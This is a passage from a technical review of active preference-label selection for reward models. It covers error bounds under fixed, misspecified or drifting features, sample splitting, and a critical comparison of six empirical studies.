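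Fresher features are one possible explanation, but batch size also affects prompt coverage and near-duplicates. Each round draws 500 new prompts, so when each pair comes from a single prompt, 1,000 labels can cover up to 1,000 prompts in batches of 125 but only 500 in a single batch. Small batches also limit the harm from near-duplicates, which the gradient shortcut handles badly. However, random selection showed no clear trend, though more prompts should have helped it too. The unweighted determinant also showed no clear trend, even though it uses the same features and shortcut. Choosing the large batches greedily would remove most of the near-duplicates and give a cleaner test of the effect of stale features.

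Frequent retraining takes little compute for the small networks in that experiment, but more for a fine-tuned backbone. Collecting 10,000 labels in batches of 125 means retraining 80 times, and rebuilding M after each retraining takes 810,000 forward passes in total. With batches of 1,000, the total is 110,000. On the processor assumed above, the rebuilding would take about five hours with the smaller batches and 43 minutes with the larger ones, not counting the retraining itself or the passes for new candidates.

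## Whether error guarantees survive wrong or stale features

Rebuilding the information matrix after retraining gives the correct M for the new features. But the standard error √(zᵀM⁻¹z) is still an approximation that is accurate only with many labels, and it assumes the features were known before labeling began. Several theorems instead prove a bound on the error of a predicted reward gap. How much of that bound still holds depends on whether the features are frozen, slightly wrong, out of date, or trained on the same labels as the head.

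### A bound for fixed features

The confidence intervals of Zhao and Jun come from a theorem that Jun, Jain and colleagues (2020) proved in *Improved Confidence Bounds for the Linear Logistic Model and Applications to Bandits*. Suppose the developers fit β̂ by maximum likelihood, with no penalty, to n labels on k distinct pairs. Let M be the information matrix at the true β, let δ be a failure probability of at most 1/e, and let

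γ(d) = 64[d log 6 + log((2 + k)/δ)].

Then for any one pair fixed in advance, with z of length at most 1, the error satisfies

|zᵀβ̂ − zᵀβ| ≤ 2.4 √(zᵀM⁻¹z) √log(2(2 + k)/δ)

with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that

- the true reward gap of every pair is exactly zᵀβ (realizability)
- each label, given its own z, is independent of the feature differences of all the other labelled pairs
- zᵀM⁻¹z is at most 1/γ(d) for every labelled pair, so that the labels carry enough information.

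With two distinct pairs and δ = 0.05, the bound gives an interval that extends 5.4 standard errors on each side, compared with 1.96 under the normal approximation. The number of features affects the width only through M. Computing M at β̂ instead of the unknown β widens the interval by a factor of at most √2.2, or about 1.5.

Active selection breaks the independence condition, even with frozen features. Suppose annotators are evenly divided on a pair, and the developers ask once, stop if the first response wins, and ask once more if it loses. The stopping rule alone raises the first response's average share of the wins from 50% to 62.5%. The likelihood is still correct, but the estimate no longer has the distribution that the theorem assumes, because the developers used earlier labels to decide what to ask next.

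The main algorithm of Zhao and Jun therefore uses its adaptively collected labels only to choose which pairs to query. It then sends all those pairs to annotators again and fits the final β̂ to the new answers alone, which doubles the number of labels collected after a warm-up stage. Their simpler greedy method skips this step, so the theorem does not cover the model it returns. Jun and colleagues describe an earlier bound that allows adaptive choices, but it is wider by a factor of about √d. With 64 features, the intervals are eight times as wide, and making up the difference takes 64 times as many labels, far more than the doubling that relabeling requires.

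### The information condition

The third condition looks harmless but requires an enormous number of labels. The leverages p(1 − p)zᵀM⁻¹z of the labelled pairs add up to tr(M⁻¹M) = d. Since p(1 − p) never exceeds 1/4, the sum of zᵀM⁻¹z over the n labels is at least 4d. If no term exceeds 1/γ(d), the sum is at most n/γ(d). Therefore

n ≥ 4dγ(d).

For d = 4,096 and δ = 0.05, γ(d) is about 470,000, so the minimum is 16,384 × 470,000, or 7.7 billion labels. The table gives this minimum for three values of d, assuming k = d, the fewest distinct pairs that can give M full rank. It also gives the minimum under the condition that Jun and colleagues use in their proof, which is about 35 times stricter than the one in their theorem's statement.

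| Features | Condition of Zhao and Jun | Condition in the proof of Jun and colleagues | If zᵀM⁻¹z ≤ 1 were enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,100 | 2,300 | 8 |
| 64 | 2.0 million | 650,000 | 256 |
| 4,096 | 7.7 billion | 2.3 billion | 16,384 |

These are minimum counts, and an uneven design needs more labels. In the two-feature example with 100 labels on (3, 0) and 100 on (0, 1), the largest zᵀM⁻¹z is 0.22 but the limit is 0.002, so the theorem would apply only after about 22,600 labels in the same proportions.

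The condition may be much stricter than necessary. Jun and colleagues observed in experiments that zᵀM⁻¹z has to stay below some constant, but they found no case in which it had to shrink as d grew. The last column shows how much would change if a constant limit of 1 sufficed. A design that fails the condition may still produce an accurate reward model, but this theorem does not bound its error.

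Sharper results exist for average error. In *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression*, Chardon, Lerasle and Mourtada (2024) study how the existence of the maximum-likelihood fit and its average logistic loss depend on the number of features and the signal strength. Their sharpest guarantees assume a correct model and normally distributed features, but the features in an actively chosen batch of comparisons are unlikely to be normally distributed. This matters because they find that with binary features, the fit's behaviour is highly sensitive to the direction of β.

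For a frozen body with a refitted head, the bound holds if the reward is exactly linear in the features and the developers collect enough labels without using earlier labels to choose later queries. Kveton and colleagues' d/√n rate for ADPO also depends on fixed features and an exactly linear model.

### Frozen features that are slightly wrong

A frozen embedding is unlikely to make the reward exactly linear, so suppose that, for some β, every true reward gap is within ε of zᵀβ. For example, if each response's score is off by at most 0.025, then ε is 0.05.

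Small departures from linearity can add up to a large prediction error. For example, suppose a design uses d comparisons that each isolate one feature, so that the first has z = (1, 0, …, 0), the second has z = (0, 1, 0, …, 0) and so on. If each true gap is ε above the linear value, then even with unlimited labels the fit overestimates each weight by ε. For a new pair with z = (1/√d, …, 1/√d), which also has length 1, the predicted gap is too large by d × ε/√d = ε√d. With 4,096 features and ε = 0.05, that is 3.2, enough to move a predicted probability from 50% to 96%.

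Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, show that a good design keeps the error from growing much faster than this. They work with numerical rewards and least squares. Let ρᵢ be the proportion of measurements on item i, let Δᵢ be that item's departure from linearity, and let G = Σ ρᵢzᵢzᵢᵀ. The departures change the prediction for z by

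Σ ρᵢΔᵢ zᵀG⁻¹zᵢ,

which is at most ε√(zᵀG⁻¹z) in size. A theorem of Kiefer and Wolfowitz from 1960 supplies the last step. In linear regression, the proportions that maximise det G also minimise the largest value of zᵀG⁻¹z, and that value is exactly d. The D-optimal design is therefore also G-optimal, and it limits the effect of the departures to ε√d.

An exactly optimal design may need many distinct items, so Lattimore and colleagues use a near-optimal design with at most 4d log log d + 16 items, or about 380 for d = 64 features. Without label noise, the total error is then at most ε(1 + √(2d)). For ε = 0.05, this bound is 0.62 with 64 features and 4.6 with 4,096. More labels reduce the error from noise but not this error.

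They also prove that no method can do much better on every set of features. A high-dimensional space can contain a huge number of nearly perpendicular vectors, so one exceptional item can be hard to find among millions even when every reward is within ε of a linear function. With 4,096 features, there are cases where finding an item within 10ε of the best takes at least 84 queries on average, and finding one within 5ε takes at least 390 million.

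This √d factor applies to the worst item. If the test and training items come from the same distribution, the average squared error is of order d/n + ε², and d does not multiply ε. An optimal design loses some of this protection because, unlike random selection, it makes the training distribution differ from the test distribution.

A small example shows when the exchange stops being worthwhile. Suppose pairs differ by an attribute u between 0 and 1, the true gap is u³/2, and the model fits a straight line βu. The odds are fairly close to even for every pair, so each label contributes about 0.25u² to the information about β. The D-optimal design therefore puts every label on u = 1. With many labels, it estimates β as 0.5, which gives the correct gap at u = 1 but one that is too high for u between 0 and 1. Spreading the labels evenly over the range gives an estimate of 0.3. The estimates differ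 because no single β fits the true gap over the whole range, so the fitted line depends on where the labels are placed.

The table gives the approximate mean squared error of the predicted gap, averaged evenly over u and including both noise and bias.

| Where the labels go | 50 labels | 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| All on u = 1 (D-optimal) | 0.046 | 0.020 |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 0.086 | 0.010 |
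| All on u = 0.77 | 0.050 | 0.008 |

The D-optimal design is better than an even spread up to 200 labels and worse after that. Statisticians who design experiments to withstand model error minimise the sum of variance and squared bias, rather than variance alone. Here that means moving the labels inward from the extreme. Labels at u = 0.77 have the same bias as an even spread and 44% less variance. But finding that point required knowing that the departure was cubic. Robust designs need some assumption about the form and size of the error, and nobody has a reliable one for a language model's embedding. Mixing random pairs into each batch requires less knowledge, though long feature differences still influence the fit more than short ones.

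Model error can also make a design's forecast of its accuracy badly wrong. In one simulation, Du and colleagues used language-model judges that chose the first response of a pair 60% of the time when people were evenly divided. They measured scaled loss, which is the loss of the resulting policy multiplied by the number of judge labels. A model with no term for the judges' bias forecast a scaled loss of 0.39, lower than the forecast from any model that included one, but the actual figure was 27.6. With the right term, the forecast was 0.69 and the result 0.70. Adding one unnecessary term raised the loss only to 0.76, but using six terms, enough to explain any judge behaviour on the six kinds of comparison, raised it to 4.0. It is therefore safer to include a few spare features than to risk leaving out one that matters.

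### Designing on old features and fitting on new ones

Now suppose the developers choose a batch with the features of the current model and then fit the final head on the features of a later one. Write the new feature difference of each pair as

z′ = Az + w,

where A is one invertible matrix for all pairs and w is the part of the change that A does not reproduce. If every w is zero, the change is an invertible linear map and leaves all the prediction variances as they were. The question is how much a nonzero w can raise them.

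Let M be the sum of p(1 − p)zzᵀ over the labelled pairs, and M′ the same sum with z′ in place of z. Both use the annotators' true probabilities, which retraining does not change. The leftover drift of the labelled pairs has its own matrix, W = Σ p(1 − p)wwᵀ. Let κ be the smallest number for which

xᵀWx ≤ κ² xᵀAMAᵀx for every vector x,

and assume that κ is below 1. In words, the leftover drift of the labelled pairs is at most a fraction κ of their linearly transformed differences, whichever direction one looks in. By the triangle inequality,

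√(xᵀM′x) ≥ √(xᵀAMAᵀx) − √(xᵀWx) ≥ (1 − κ)√(xᵀAMAᵀx).

The new matrix therefore holds at least (1 − κ)² times the information in AMAᵀ along every direction, and its inverse is correspondingly limited. Applying this to z′ = Az + w and using the triangle inequality once more gives

√(z′ᵀM′⁻¹z′) ≤ [√(zᵀM⁻¹z) + √(vᵀM⁻¹v)]/(1 − κ), where v = A⁻¹w.

The first term in the brackets is the pair's old standard error. The second is the standard error the old model would have given a pair whose feature difference equaled the drift. A well-spread design keeps the second term small for any modest drift. The bound is too large to be useful when the drift points in a direction the design left unqueried, because M holds little information there and vᵀM⁻¹v is large.

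For example, let M = diag(100, 1), let A be the identity, and suppose the labelled pairs have not drifted. A pair with z = (1, 0) has a standard error of 0.1. A drift of 0.5 in this pair raises its standard error to 0.15 if the drift is along the first feature, and to 0.51 if it is along the second.

The same effect can ruin a design that was optimal when the developers chose it. Suppose they must choose two of three pairs to label equally often. Each pair has even odds, and the feature differences are a = (2, 0), c = (0, 1) and e = (1, 1). The designs {a, c} and {a, e} tie for the largest determinant. The developers pick {a, c} and collect 100 labels on each pair. Retraining then changes the three differences to (2, 0), (1.8, 0.3) and (0.5, 1).

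Pairs a and c now point in almost the same direction. With one label on each pair, the determinant of {a, c} falls from 0.25 to 0.0225, while that of {a, e} stays at 0.25. The efficiency of the chosen design, {a, c}, relative to {a, e} is √(0.0225/0.25) = 0.3, so it needs about 3.3 times as many labels for the same precision. The standard error of the predicted gap for e rises from 0.22 to 0.86. The bound above, with A chosen to fit a and c exactly, gives 1.02.

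The labelled pairs would not have revealed the problem. With two features, some matrix A always reproduces the drift of two linearly independent pairs exactly, so κ is 0 and the change looks harmless. The nonlinear part shows up only in e, which is unlabelled. This is another reason to measure drift on pairs outside the training set.

A later batch can repair the damage. If the developers recompute all three differences and put the next 200 labels on e, the combined design of 400 labels has an efficiency of 93%. If they stop after the first batch or keep using the old features, the efficiency stays at 30%. Stale features therefore do the most harm in the last batch before the final fit, which no later batch can correct, and in schedules with only a few large batches.

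### Features trained on the same labels

The discussion so far has left open where the new features come from. In practice, they come from training the body on the same labels used to fit the head. The independence condition then fails more seriously, because each pair's feature difference depends on its own label as well as the labels of all the other pairs.

Suppose annotators are evenly divided on each of 100 pairs, so there is nothing to learn. Training selects, from 1,000 meaningless features that are each +1 or −1 at random for every pair, the one that best matches the labels. That feature will typically agree with about 66 of the 100 labels. Logistic regression then gives it a weight of 0.66 with a standard error of 0.21, about three standard errors from the true weight of zero. On 100 new labels, the same feature would agree with about 50. In a reward model, gradient descent selects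 from a far larger set of features, though it doesn't search the set exhaustively.

Sample splitting restores independence by using different labels for the body and the head. The developers

1. train the body and a provisional head on one set of labels, then freeze the body;
2. compute features for the candidate pool and select one new batch, using the provisional head for p̂;
3. collect the new labels and refit only the head, using only those labels.

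Given the first set of labels, the features and the batch are fixed before any new label arrives. The fixed-feature bound then applies to the refitted head if the reward is linear in the frozen features and the batch meets the information condition. The developers must choose the whole batch at once, because choosing it in stages would make it adaptive again. If the reward is not exactly linear in the frozen features, the bias of up to about ε√d remains, because splitting the data does not correct the features.

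Splitting the labels evenly between the body and the head makes the head's standard errors about 1.4 times as large as they would be with all the labels, and the body never learns from the head's half. If the developers later retrain the whole model on all the labels, they will probably get a better reward model, but the guarantee covers only the split model.

With randomly chosen pairs, statisticians often recover the lost precision by repeating the procedure with the two halves exchanged. For a reward model, they would average the two sets of scores rather than the head weights, which are not comparable because the two bodies have different features. The exchange does not work directly with active selection, because the developers used labels from the first half to choose the second, so the first half's labels are not independent of the second half's pairs. It is valid only if the developers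 chose each half without using the other's labels.

### Bounds for a body that keeps training

Some theorems allow the body to train on all the labels without splitting them. They handle the dependence by assuming the network is so wide that its weights barely move during training, as in neural tangent kernel theory. In *Neural Contextual Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2020) proved the first regret bound for a method that trains the whole network but explores with only the last layer. The method uses numerical rewards instead of comparisons.

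Their algorithm, Neural-LinUCB, chooses the action with the largest value of

φᵀβ̂ + α√(φᵀV⁻¹φ), where V = λI + Σ φφᵀ.

Each term in V uses the features from the version of the network that made that choice. The algorithm retrains the body at fixed intervals but never recomputes the old terms, so the theorem directly concerns stale features. After T rounds with a network of width m and L hidden layers, the regret is at most

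Õ(d√T) + Õ(L³d^(5/2) T E/m^(1/6)).

The first term is the usual one for learning β with fixed features. The second comes from learning the features, and E measures the distance between the true rewards and the network's predictions, weighted by the inverse of the kernel matrix. The proof requires a kernel matrix without zero eigenvalues, very small training steps, and network gradients that vary smoothly enough between inputs.

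The proof writes each reward as a linear function of the current features plus a remainder, which represents what the body has not yet learned. It therefore treats drift as a form of model error, like the departures Δᵢ above. Xu and colleagues state that remainders of size at most U shift the fitted head weights by at most 2Ud, but this bound looks too small. With one feature, λ = 1, a million observations at φ = 0.01 and a constant remainder of U, the shift is about 99U, whereas the bound is 2U. The bound needs a further condition to rule out such cases.

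Even as stated, the bound requires an unrealistic width. If E stays bounded, the second term grows no faster than √T once m is at least T³, which is a billion units for 1,000 rounds. The experiments used 15,000 rounds, two hidden layers and 2,000 units. With only nine features, and with E and every constant and logarithm set to 1, the second term is about 8 million, but the regret cannot exceed 15,000 because rewards lie between 0 and 1.

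In those experiments Neural-LinUCB nevertheless had lower regret than both NeuralUCB and the NeuralLinear method of Riquelme and colleagues on three datasets. NeuralLinear, as originally described, rebuilds its matrix from new features, but it also explores differently from Neural-LinUCB. NeuralUCB had to use a diagonal approximation to its matrix. The results therefore cannot isolate the effect of stale features.

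For comparisons, the required network width rises from T³ to T⁶ in the analysis by Oh and colleagues because of the logistic model. Xu and colleagues use the explicit formula that least squares gives for the head to bound the size of its weights. Logistic regression has no such formula, so Oh and colleagues first prove a loose bound that grows with the number of rounds, then use the network's width to tighten it. They note that a direct proof that the weights stay bounded would reduce the required width to T³.

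Their bound also shows that learning the features adds regret even when the labels contain almost no noise. With fixed features, methods that account for the variance of each outcome can keep regret at order d when the outcomes are almost certain. Oh and colleagues cannot achieve this with a trained network body, because errors in the representation still accumulate.

Both analyses assume that the true reward is linear in some unknown set of d features. Unlike realizability for a given φ, this assumption rules out no reward function, because one of the unknown features could be the reward itself. They do restrict the reward by requiring the network to be able to approximate it while staying very close to its random starting weights. Fine-tuned reward models start from pretrained weights, and their last-layer features can change a great deal within a few dozen steps, so neither bound describes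 them.

### The price of a learned representation

The most precise account of what a learned representation costs comes from Du and colleagues, but their learned representation describes the bias of a judge, not the reward. They model the log-odds of a human choice as zᵀβ and those of a language-model judge as

zᵀβ + bᵀa,

where b is a short vector that describes the comparison and a is a set of weights for the judge's departures from human preferences. They learn b from m earlier comparisons, each with a human and a judge label, and then freeze it. They estimate β and a from new human labels and n new judge labels. The features behind z stay fixed throughout, so the theorem does not cover a reward model whose body changes.

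The paper's formula for the expected loss of the resulting policy is Φ/n + C/m. If b were known exactly, only the Φ/n term would remain. C adds up the variance and squared bias of the errors in b, weighted by how far each error shifts β and how much that shift changes the policy. The proof requires the old and new labels to be independent, so the approach is a form of sample splitting.

A simulation with known constants, Φ = 1.02 and C = 0.26, agreed well with the formula. When m was a quarter of n, the formula predicted that n times the loss would be 2.04. The simulated values were 1.89 for n = 960, 1.99 for n = 3,840 and 2.05 for n = 15,360. At that ratio, half of the loss comes from the representation, however much data is collected.

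The size of an error in b poorly predicts how much harm it does. If the error is a combination of the entries of b, refitting a fully corrects for it. Du and colleagues simulated two errors of equal length, one aligned with the direction that most affects β and one almost perpendicular to it. The loss grew quadratically with the size of the first error and much less with the size of the second. For the representation error to be negligible in general, the errors in log-odds must shrink faster than n^(−1/4), and their direct effect on β must shrink faster than n^(−1/2). At n = 10,000 labels, these rates equal 0.1 and 0.01.

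The formula also explains why the design of Du and colleagues loses to a simpler one when m is small. Their design chooses comparisons that separate the judge's bias from the reward, while the simpler one maximises apparent information about the reward. Multiplied by n, the difference between their losses approaches

(Φ₁ − Φ₂) + (n/m)(C₁ − C₂),

where 1 marks their design and 2 the simpler one. With n = 960, they measured the following differences, averaged over 300 sets of earlier data. Positive values favour the simpler design.

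| m/n | Difference in scaled loss |
|---|---|
| 1/4 | +1.59 |
| 1/2 | +0.77 |
| 1 | −0.04 |
| 2 | −0.45 |

The difference at m = n is too small to distinguish from zero. Their design relies on b to separate bias from reward, so a wrong b degrades it more. The numbers also fit the formula fairly well. With a known representation, the scaled losses in this simulation were 0.43 and 1.14. If that gap of 0.71 carries over, each of the four measurements implies a value of C₁ − C₂ between 0.53 and 0.74.

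If a similar formula held for reward features, it would also determine how to divide a budget of N labels between the body (m labels) and the head (n labels). The sum Φ/n + C/m, with n + m = N, is smallest when n/m = √(Φ/C). With the constants from the first simulation, the best split gives a third of the labels to the body, and the loss is about 2.3/N. If the representation were already known and all N labels went to the head, the loss would be 1.02/N. For a neural reward model, C is unknown, and the body's error may not shrink as 1/m.

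## What experiments with language models show

No error bound yet covers a reward model of ordinary size whose features keep changing as it trains, so the evidence for last-layer designs in that setting is experimental. Five of the six studies in the table below report that choosing comparisons by design works better than choosing them at random. The sixth, *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), reports little or no benefit from active selection in online DPO, where the language model generates its own candidate responses as it learns. That study tested a selection rule based on entropy and reward margins rather than a last-layer design.

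| Study | Backbone retrained | Basis for selection | Source of labels | Feature drift measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | No, only a small network on top | Last layer of that network | Reward model | No |
| Zhao and Jun | No | Frozen embedding | Recorded human choices | None to measure |
| Du and colleagues | No | Two frozen features | Recorded human choices and language-model judges | None to measure |
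| Kveton and colleagues | Yes, by DPO | Last layer of the policy | Recorded rankings | No |
| Lin and colleagues | Yes, by DPO | Gradients of the policy | Reward model | No |
| Oh, Lee and colleagues | Yes, by DPO | Entropy and reward margin | Reward models and GPT-5 models | No |

None of the three studies that trained the backbone measured how far the features moved. A simple test would run the same design twice, once recomputing φ in every round and once keeping φ from the first round, but none of the six studies did this. Their results therefore evaluate each procedure as a whole, and the effect of stale features is unknown.

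### Last-layer designs on a small network

Shen and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of last-layer rules. They used frozen embeddings from Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, and prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets. The same reward model labelled the pairs and supplied the true scores for 2,000 test prompts.

D-opt and its past-aware version did better than random selection and the five other rules. Their results also varied less across the five random seeds, while several of the other methods were unstable from round to round. The two D-optimal rules also did better with comparisons across prompts. Doubling the number of prompts per round to 1,000 changed little. Shen and colleagues plot these results but don't tabulate them, so it is hard to estimate how many labels the rules saved.

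D-opt did better than both the unweighted determinant, which leaves out p̂, and entropy sampling, which leaves out z, so both p̂ and z seem to matter. However, no rule in the comparison applied a D-optimal design to the frozen embeddings themselves, so fixed features might have worked just as well as the last layer of a network that changed every round.

### Human choices and frozen features

Zhao and Jun trained their linear head on the human choices recorded in Anthropic's data. They collected 50 labels at a time and averaged over 50 random splits of the data. Their greedy rule picks the pair whose confidence interval would have to shrink the most before it excluded zero, which is the pair with the largest difference between the interval's half-width and the size of the predicted gap.

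The greedy rule was more accurate on held-out human choices than the five alternatives. The D-optimal rule did well early but improved little later. Choosing the pairs with the smallest predicted gaps gave low accuracy at first, but its final accuracy was close to that of the greedy rule.

Zhao and Jun attribute the D-optimal rule's stall to its being non-adaptive, meaning that it makes no use of the labels it collects. That does not fit their own formula for it, which weights every pair by p̂(1 − p̂) at the current estimate. An example from their theory offers a better explanation. Suppose each of d pairs isolates one feature, and every true weight is 1 except for a single small weight ε. A D-optimal rule divides the labels evenly, so it needs a number proportional to d/ε² to get every sign right. The greedy rule stops querying a pair once its sign is clear and needs a number proportional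 to d + 1/ε². With d = 64 and ε = 0.1, these quantities are 6,400 and 164. (Both leave out logarithmic factors.)

Pairwise accuracy measures only whether the reward model gets the sign of each reward difference right, so it suits a rule designed to do that. Zhao and Jun also ran a test closer to practice, in which the reward model picks the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts. Qwen2.5 7B generated the responses, and two larger reward models judged the picks. The greedy rule scored higher than every alternative at all three label budgets, but its lead over the D-optimal rule was among the smaller ones, and some of the confidence intervals in this test include zero.

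Favoring near-ties can also perform poorly. In a simulation by Zhao and Jun with 100 pairs and 15 features, the 40 pairs with small gaps all lay along one shared direction, apart from their common reward component. The smallest-gap rule used most of its labels on these pairs and left the other directions uncertain. After 20,000 labels, it had settled far fewer preferences than any other method, including random selection.

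Du and colleagues report the most detailed numbers. They used 49,635 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, 17 language-model judges and their two-dimensional reduction of frozen Qwen3 embeddings. Each run had 32 to 512 human labels and 256 to 1,024 judge labels. The table shows averages over all 15 combinations of these label budgets, all 17 judges and 15 random splits.

| Selection of judge labels | Proxy regret (thousandths) | Cross-entropy | Accuracy |
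|---|---|---|---|
| No new labels at all | 8.86 | 0.6752 | 57.82% |
| Human labels only | 18.25 | 0.6829 | 56.84% |
| Random | 4.88 | 0.6727 | 58.22% |
| Entropy | 13.42 | 0.6784 | 57.10% |
| D-opt | 2.45 | 0.6703 | 58.19% |
| Du and colleagues' design | 1.99 | 0.6699 | 58.27% |

Proxy regret compares the policy that the fitted reward would produce with the policy from a reference reward, which Du and colleagues fitted to a separate set of human choices. D-opt had half the proxy regret of random selection but was no more accurate at predicting which response people preferred. Du and colleagues' own design was 0.05 percentage points more accurate than random selection, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.17.

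Accuracy changes only when a prediction crosses 50%, whereas cross-entropy, the average of −log p for the human choices, changes with every shift in probability. A model that always predicted 50% would score 0.6931. Random selection improved on that by 0.0204 and D-opt by 0.0228, or about 12% more. The gain in predicting human choices is real but far smaller than the halved regret suggests. The reference reward uses the same two features as the fitted one, so proxy regret does not measure any part of human preferences that those features leave out.

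Entropy sampling did worse than collecting no new labels, probably because it favors pairs with even odds, whose predicted gap is near zero. With only two features, such pairs point in nearly the same direction and provide little information about the length of β. Human labels alone probably did poorly because the final fit has no penalty and does not reuse the 128 comparisons behind the initial estimate, so a few dozen labels can move the weights a long way.

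Past-aware D-opt had a regret of 2.46, almost identical to that of plain D-opt, which is unsurprising because the past information came from only those 128 comparisons. The advantage of Du and colleagues' design over D-opt also depended on the budget. With 32 human and 256 judge labels, its regret was 1.54 thousandths lower than D-opt's. With 512 human and 1,024 judge labels, D-opt was ahead by 0.10 thousandths, too little to distinguish from zero.

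The set-up limits what these results imply for human annotation. The selection rules chose only which pairs the language-model judges would label, while the human labels came from a reserve that every method shared. The budgets, which were at most 1,536 labels, also exclude the 8,575 comparisons used to learn the two features. The experiment supports D-optimal selection once good features exist, but it does not test whether a team starting without them would save labels overall.

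### Policies that keep training

Kveton and colleagues first tested ADPO where its assumptions hold. They built preference data from two collections of labelled images, using 384 fixed features and choices simulated from a logistic model. ADPO's largest error over all pairs was never worse than that of random selection, the unweighted design or the maximum-difference rule, and with more labels its average error and error rate were also lower than theirs. ADPO+ needed fewer than 8,192 labels to match the largest error of random selection with 32,768. But ADPO+ needs a dataset that already has labels, so it reduces the training data fourfold without reducing annotation.

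The language model experiments trained Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-3 using 5,000 prompts, with two responses each, from Nectar, a public dataset of responses ranked by GPT-4. ADPO was among the best three of the five methods, a weaker result than in the image experiments.

Even this result is hard to interpret, because accuracy is averaged over all 5,000 pairs, including those the policy has just trained on. Suppose a policy ranks 60% of the pairs correctly and then memorises the labels of 1,000 pairs without learning anything general. Accuracy rises to 68% if those pairs are a random sample, and to 70% if they are pairs the policy ranked correctly only half the time. A rule that selects uncertain pairs would therefore score two points higher than random selection through memorisation alone. Measuring accuracy on separate prompts would remove this effect.

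Lin and colleagues tested ActiveDPO on Llama 2 7B, Gemma 2B and Qwen3 4B. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts and writing long answers to questions. Each round added 50 labels. The reward model that supplied the labels also scored the trained policy's responses to 100 prompts. ActiveDPO got higher average scores than random selection and two other active rules, though in one setting its lead had disappeared by the last round. Its win rate against the initial model's responses was generally the best only in the last few rounds.

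Muldrew and colleagues' rule, which combines entropy with large predicted gaps, did well on Gemma but did worse than random selection on Llama 2. Lin and colleagues' explanation is consistent with the earlier calculation that pairs with large predicted gaps are worth labelling only while the model is overconfident.

The other active baseline was APO, an earlier design that assumes a linear reward. Lin and colleagues say the methods differ only in selection, but they add in a footnote that their version of APO did not generate new responses after each update, whereas ActiveDPO did. Some of ActiveDPO's lead over APO may therefore come from its newer responses. Studies also use the name APO for different selection rules. Kveton and colleagues describe it as a D-optimal design without the factor p(1 − p), while Zhao and Jun's implementation includes that factor and chooses the pair with the largest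 standard error.

Lin and colleagues did not run ActiveDPO with the policy's last-layer features in place of its gradients, which is the comparison most relevant to last-layer designs. They found that projecting the gradients to fewer than 8,192 numbers hurt performance and that projecting them to more did not help. Rescaling each gradient to length 1 improved results on long answers but made little difference on summaries, whose lengths vary less. These tests helped tune the gradient method, but they do not show that it is worth the extra backward pass.

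### Random selection as a rival

Oh and Lee, with colleagues, ran a larger set of comparisons against random selection. They trained low-rank adapters on four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, for harmlessness, helpfulness and general instruction following. Their judges ranged from a small, weak reward model to GPT-5, and they ran each combination with three random seeds. The active rule first selected the prompts with the highest entropy and then the pairs with the largest predicted reward gap.

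Their tables cover 27 combinations of task, judge and model. Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of them, including all six with judges from the GPT-5 family, and the active rule had the higher rate in the other 10. The widest gap among those six was for Qwen3 1.7B on harmlessness, where random selection had a win rate of 85.1% and the active rule 66.4%, a difference far larger than the standard deviations of about one point.

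The rule's design may explain much of this. Its entropy estimate sums over tokens, so it favours prompts that draw long responses. It then seeks large predicted gaps, which D-optimal selection usually avoids. The negative result therefore agrees with what Lin and colleagues saw on Llama 2 and with the poor performance of the maximum-difference rule in Shen and colleagues' tests, but it is weak evidence against D-optimal selection. As Oh, Lee and colleagues acknowledge, they tested only one active rule, and methods that seek diverse pairs might behave differently.

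But their explanation for the result would apply to any selection rule. They suggest that a pretrained model needs only slight steering, and that its own responses are suitable enough for training on random pairs of them to suffice. Lin and colleagues also note that selection methods tend to perform more similarly on larger models. No backbone in the six studies exceeded 8 billion parameters, so these experiments don't test whether selection still helps at the size of current frontier models.

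The label budget also matters. Oh, Lee and colleagues used 625 steps of 64 pairs, with each pair used four times, which implies about 10,000 labels per run. They compare the methods at the end of training, when a rule that learned faster from the first few hundred labels could already have lost its lead. Zhao and Jun's D-optimal rule had such an early lead, and in the Arena experiment the differences between designs shrank as budgets grew.

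Active selection also took 181 seconds per cycle of querying and training, compared with 9 seconds for random selection. The extra time matters most when a reward model supplies the labels, and would matter much less if people had to read and compare the responses. Last-layer selection on stored embeddings also requires far less computation than this active selection rule, which generates and scores a large pool of new responses in every cycle.

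One possible benefit of active selection, according to Oh, Lee and colleagues, is protection against collapse. On harmlessness, random selection lowered Gemma 2B's average score on seven standard benchmarks by 9.6 points with one judge and 12.4 with another, while the active rule left it nearly unchanged. The standard deviations of 14 to 16 points suggest that only one or two of the three runs failed each time. The protection did not extend to general instruction following, where the active rule had average losses of more than 9 points in three settings. Random selection had losses that large in six of all 27 settings, but with only three seeds per setting, the difference between six and three could easily be due to chance.

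### Reward models as annotators and judges

The collapsed runs also show that win rates can be misleading. In one run with Gemma 2B, the average length of sampled responses fell from 206 characters to zero by step 500, yet the trained policy's win rate against the original, as measured by the reward model, was still above 70%.

Shen and colleagues, Lin and colleagues, and Oh, Lee and colleagues each used the same model both to supply the labels and to score the result. High scores in these studies therefore mean that a procedure learned to imitate or satisfy that model. This is a valid test of label efficiency because the target is known exactly, but it is weaker evidence of how well the procedure would learn people's preferences.

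Labels from a single reward model contain no cycles and no disagreement between annotators, so they meet the Bradley–Terry assumptions more easily than human labels do. A typical reward model is also a linear head on a language model, so a linear function of another language model's features may fit its scores better than it would fit human judgement. That would make realizability look better than it is for human preferences.

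Zhao and Jun, like Du and colleagues, avoid both problems by testing against recorded human choices, but both studies froze their features. None of the six studies combines human labels with a body that keeps training, as happens when a developer fine-tunes a reward model on new annotations. Zhao and Jun's data also has only one fixed label per pair, so their experiments could not collect several people's labels for the same close call under any selection rule, even though near-ties need repeated labels.

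### Labels for a later model

Developers can keep their labels when they replace a model, but comparisons chosen for one model's features may suit its successor poorly. Lowell, Lipton and Wallace raised this problem in 2019 for text classification and tagging. They found that new kinds of model trained on examples an earlier model had selected did not consistently do better than the same kinds of model trained on randomly chosen examples.

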